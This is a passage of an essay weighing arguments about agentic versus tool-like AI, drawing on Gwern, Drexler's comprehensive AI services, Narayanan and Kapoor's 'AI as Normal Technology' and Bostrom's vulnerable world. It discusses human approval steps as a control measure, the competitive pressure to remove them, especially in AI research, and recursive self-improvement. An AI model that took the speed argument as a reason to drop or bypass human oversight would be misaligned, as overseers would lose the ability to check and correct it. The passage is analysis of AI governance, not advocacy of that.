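The economic argument starts with customers, who want to reach their destination rather than get good advice about the route. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows the system down, so a stock-trading program that waits for human checks will lose the best trades to a competitor that doesn't. Gwern adds that people who supervise a good system tend to lose their own skills, until they cause more mistakes than they correct.

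The intellectual argument, which is more original, is that an agent can save a great deal of effort by choosing what to learn from. Suppose a roofer wants to find, to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the thinnest glaze that protects a tile from frost, and knows that it is less than a millimetre. She needs about a thousand tiles if she has to choose all the thicknesses in advance, but only ten if she can choose each thickness after seeing the last result, because each test then halves the remaining range and 2^10 is 1,024. The ten tests have to be done one after another, however, so she might still prefer to test a thousand tiles at once if her freezer could hold them all.

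Gwern points to AlphaGo as a case in which acting helped. Its networks first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against themselves, which led to positions that never came up in the human games. He also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, as long as they have enough data to learn when acting is useless. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better whenever an action would help.

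The proof is valid but shows less than it seems to, because it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool and counts only performance. A hospital also cares about what happens when the system is wrong. And much of what Gwern calls agency is harmless. His examples include a network that chooses which part of a picture to examine. The program that halves the range of glazes is an agent in the same sense, but it can only name the next thickness. Someone could accept that a system learns better when it chooses its experiments and still refuse to give it access to a bank account.

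The argument about crossing fields is harder to answer. When the doses froze at the back of an old refrigerator, the solution lay in refrigeration or training nurses, and a system limited to proteins would have kept improving the protein. A company that owned a general system might find such solutions first. Bounded services could find them too, but only if another service or a person identified the problem as belonging to a different field.

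*If Anyone Builds It* says that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because their users want it. It also says that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, even when nobody is aiming for that.

Drexler doubted for several reasons that competition would push people all the way to an unrestricted agent. He thought services that can build further services would already provide everything of practical value, so an agent that modifies itself would add risk and little else. He was willing to leave tactical decisions, such as steering a car around an obstacle, to machines, because speed matters most there. In strategic decisions, quality matters more than speed. A system that can make an excellent decision can also present a short list of excellent options, and a person can choose one in a minute. He expected senior decision-makers to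 keep that choice for themselves. He also pointed out that the law requires human oversight in medicine, which makes it part of the task.

The two positions are closer than they look. Drexler's services include agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure will never go away. Drexler thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people want to see one. He also mentions machines that would simply maximise money. That is a serious problem for his claim that the incentives are weak, since a person who wants to be rich may care little about which services earned the money.

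Each of them seems to be right about different kinds of invention. If a vaccine needs two years of trials and people spend a week on each of four decisions, removing the people would save less than 4% of the time. If a program takes ten minutes to test and a person takes ten minutes to approve the next change, removing the person doubles the speed. Human approval therefore adds little delay where invention is slow for physical reasons, but a lot in software. Bounded tools would probably fall behind a general inventor first in software, which includes most of AI research.

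### Is a collection of services already general?

If the services can invent anything, together they may amount to a general inventor. Drexler accepts that the collection is general, but a base of technology is not in itself an agent. His slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, state that "Automated service development is general intelligence". In a talk at EA Global (2018), he explained that he avoids the term AGI only because people take it to mean an AGI agent. "Comprehensive" in his phrase plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

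This fits Chollet's distinction between a learner and the skill programs it produces. The translation service and the protein service are skill programs. The learner is the part of the collection that builds new services, and it determines whether the collection is general. To test this, one could give the collection a problem that none of its services can handle, such as tiles that crack for an unknown reason. If it builds what it needs and finds the answer, the collection as a whole is general. If engineers have to work out what kind of service to build, the collection is a very good method of invention, but the engineers are still the inventors.

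So a few narrow systems might be enough for people who would be content with better vaccines and better tiles, but anyone who wants a machine-made answer to every problem will need generality somewhere.

Spreading generality over many services reduces only part of the danger. If no service has a goal that outlasts its task, there is less reason to expect the collection to pursue ends of its own. But the crime syndicate could still order its services one at a time, unless the providers checked what their customers were doing. A comprehensive collection would also draw inventions from Bostrom's urn as fast as a single machine with the same abilities. One remedy Bostrom suggests resembles Drexler's model. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't own the machines that make it.

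### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for a safe level of generality is misdirected. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that the effects of AI depend mainly on how people adopt and control it. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to the industrial revolution. Narayanan, of Princeton University, restated the argument in a keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

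Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from a technology to its effects into four stages. Models gain new abilities, companies turn the abilities into products, early users learn how to work with them, and finally whole organisations and their rules change. The last stage takes decades. Factories needed about forty years to reorganise around electric power, and Narayanan thinks the equivalent for AI has hardly begun, even in software. On this view, no single level of ability, including AGI, will suddenly transform the economy.

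Poor reliability is one reason adoption is slow. Narayanan describes an agent that is 70% accurate. It might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so people can give it those and do the rest themselves. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

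Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and working without people. Aguirre's list is similar, but he names a combination that people should refuse to build, rather than one that doesn't yet work well enough to use. If reliability improves, Narayanan's obstacle disappears and Aguirre's reason for refusing becomes more pressing.

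Narayanan argues partly from AI's unreliability, but he also wants people to stay in control as a matter of policy, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does all the lifting. Others imagine AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people, and ask how to make sure such systems have good goals. He answers that this future would already be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, whatever goals the systems had.

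Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that competition will quickly replace every tool with an agent. A hospital can't hand its patients over to a better model the week it comes out. But slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. Hospitals and factories may take decades to benefit from an invention that a few people could abuse within days, because a criminal doesn't need to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Bostrom's easy bomb would be a catastrophe even if 99.99% of people never used it.

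Narayanan makes one explicit exception, saying the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that it would lead directly to everything people associate with it. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor even though the AI had only tried many small adjustments and kept those that raised a score. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI would be a far greater achievement. He expects AI to improve most where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency, and least where nobody knows how to measure success. He presents his explanation of why AI lags in creativity as hypotheses that still need testing.

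The exception covers AI research, where his other arguments are weakest. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without persuading any customers, and waiting for human approval delays that work more than it delays a vaccine trial. If people rely on approval steps to keep control, they will be most tempted to remove them in AI research.
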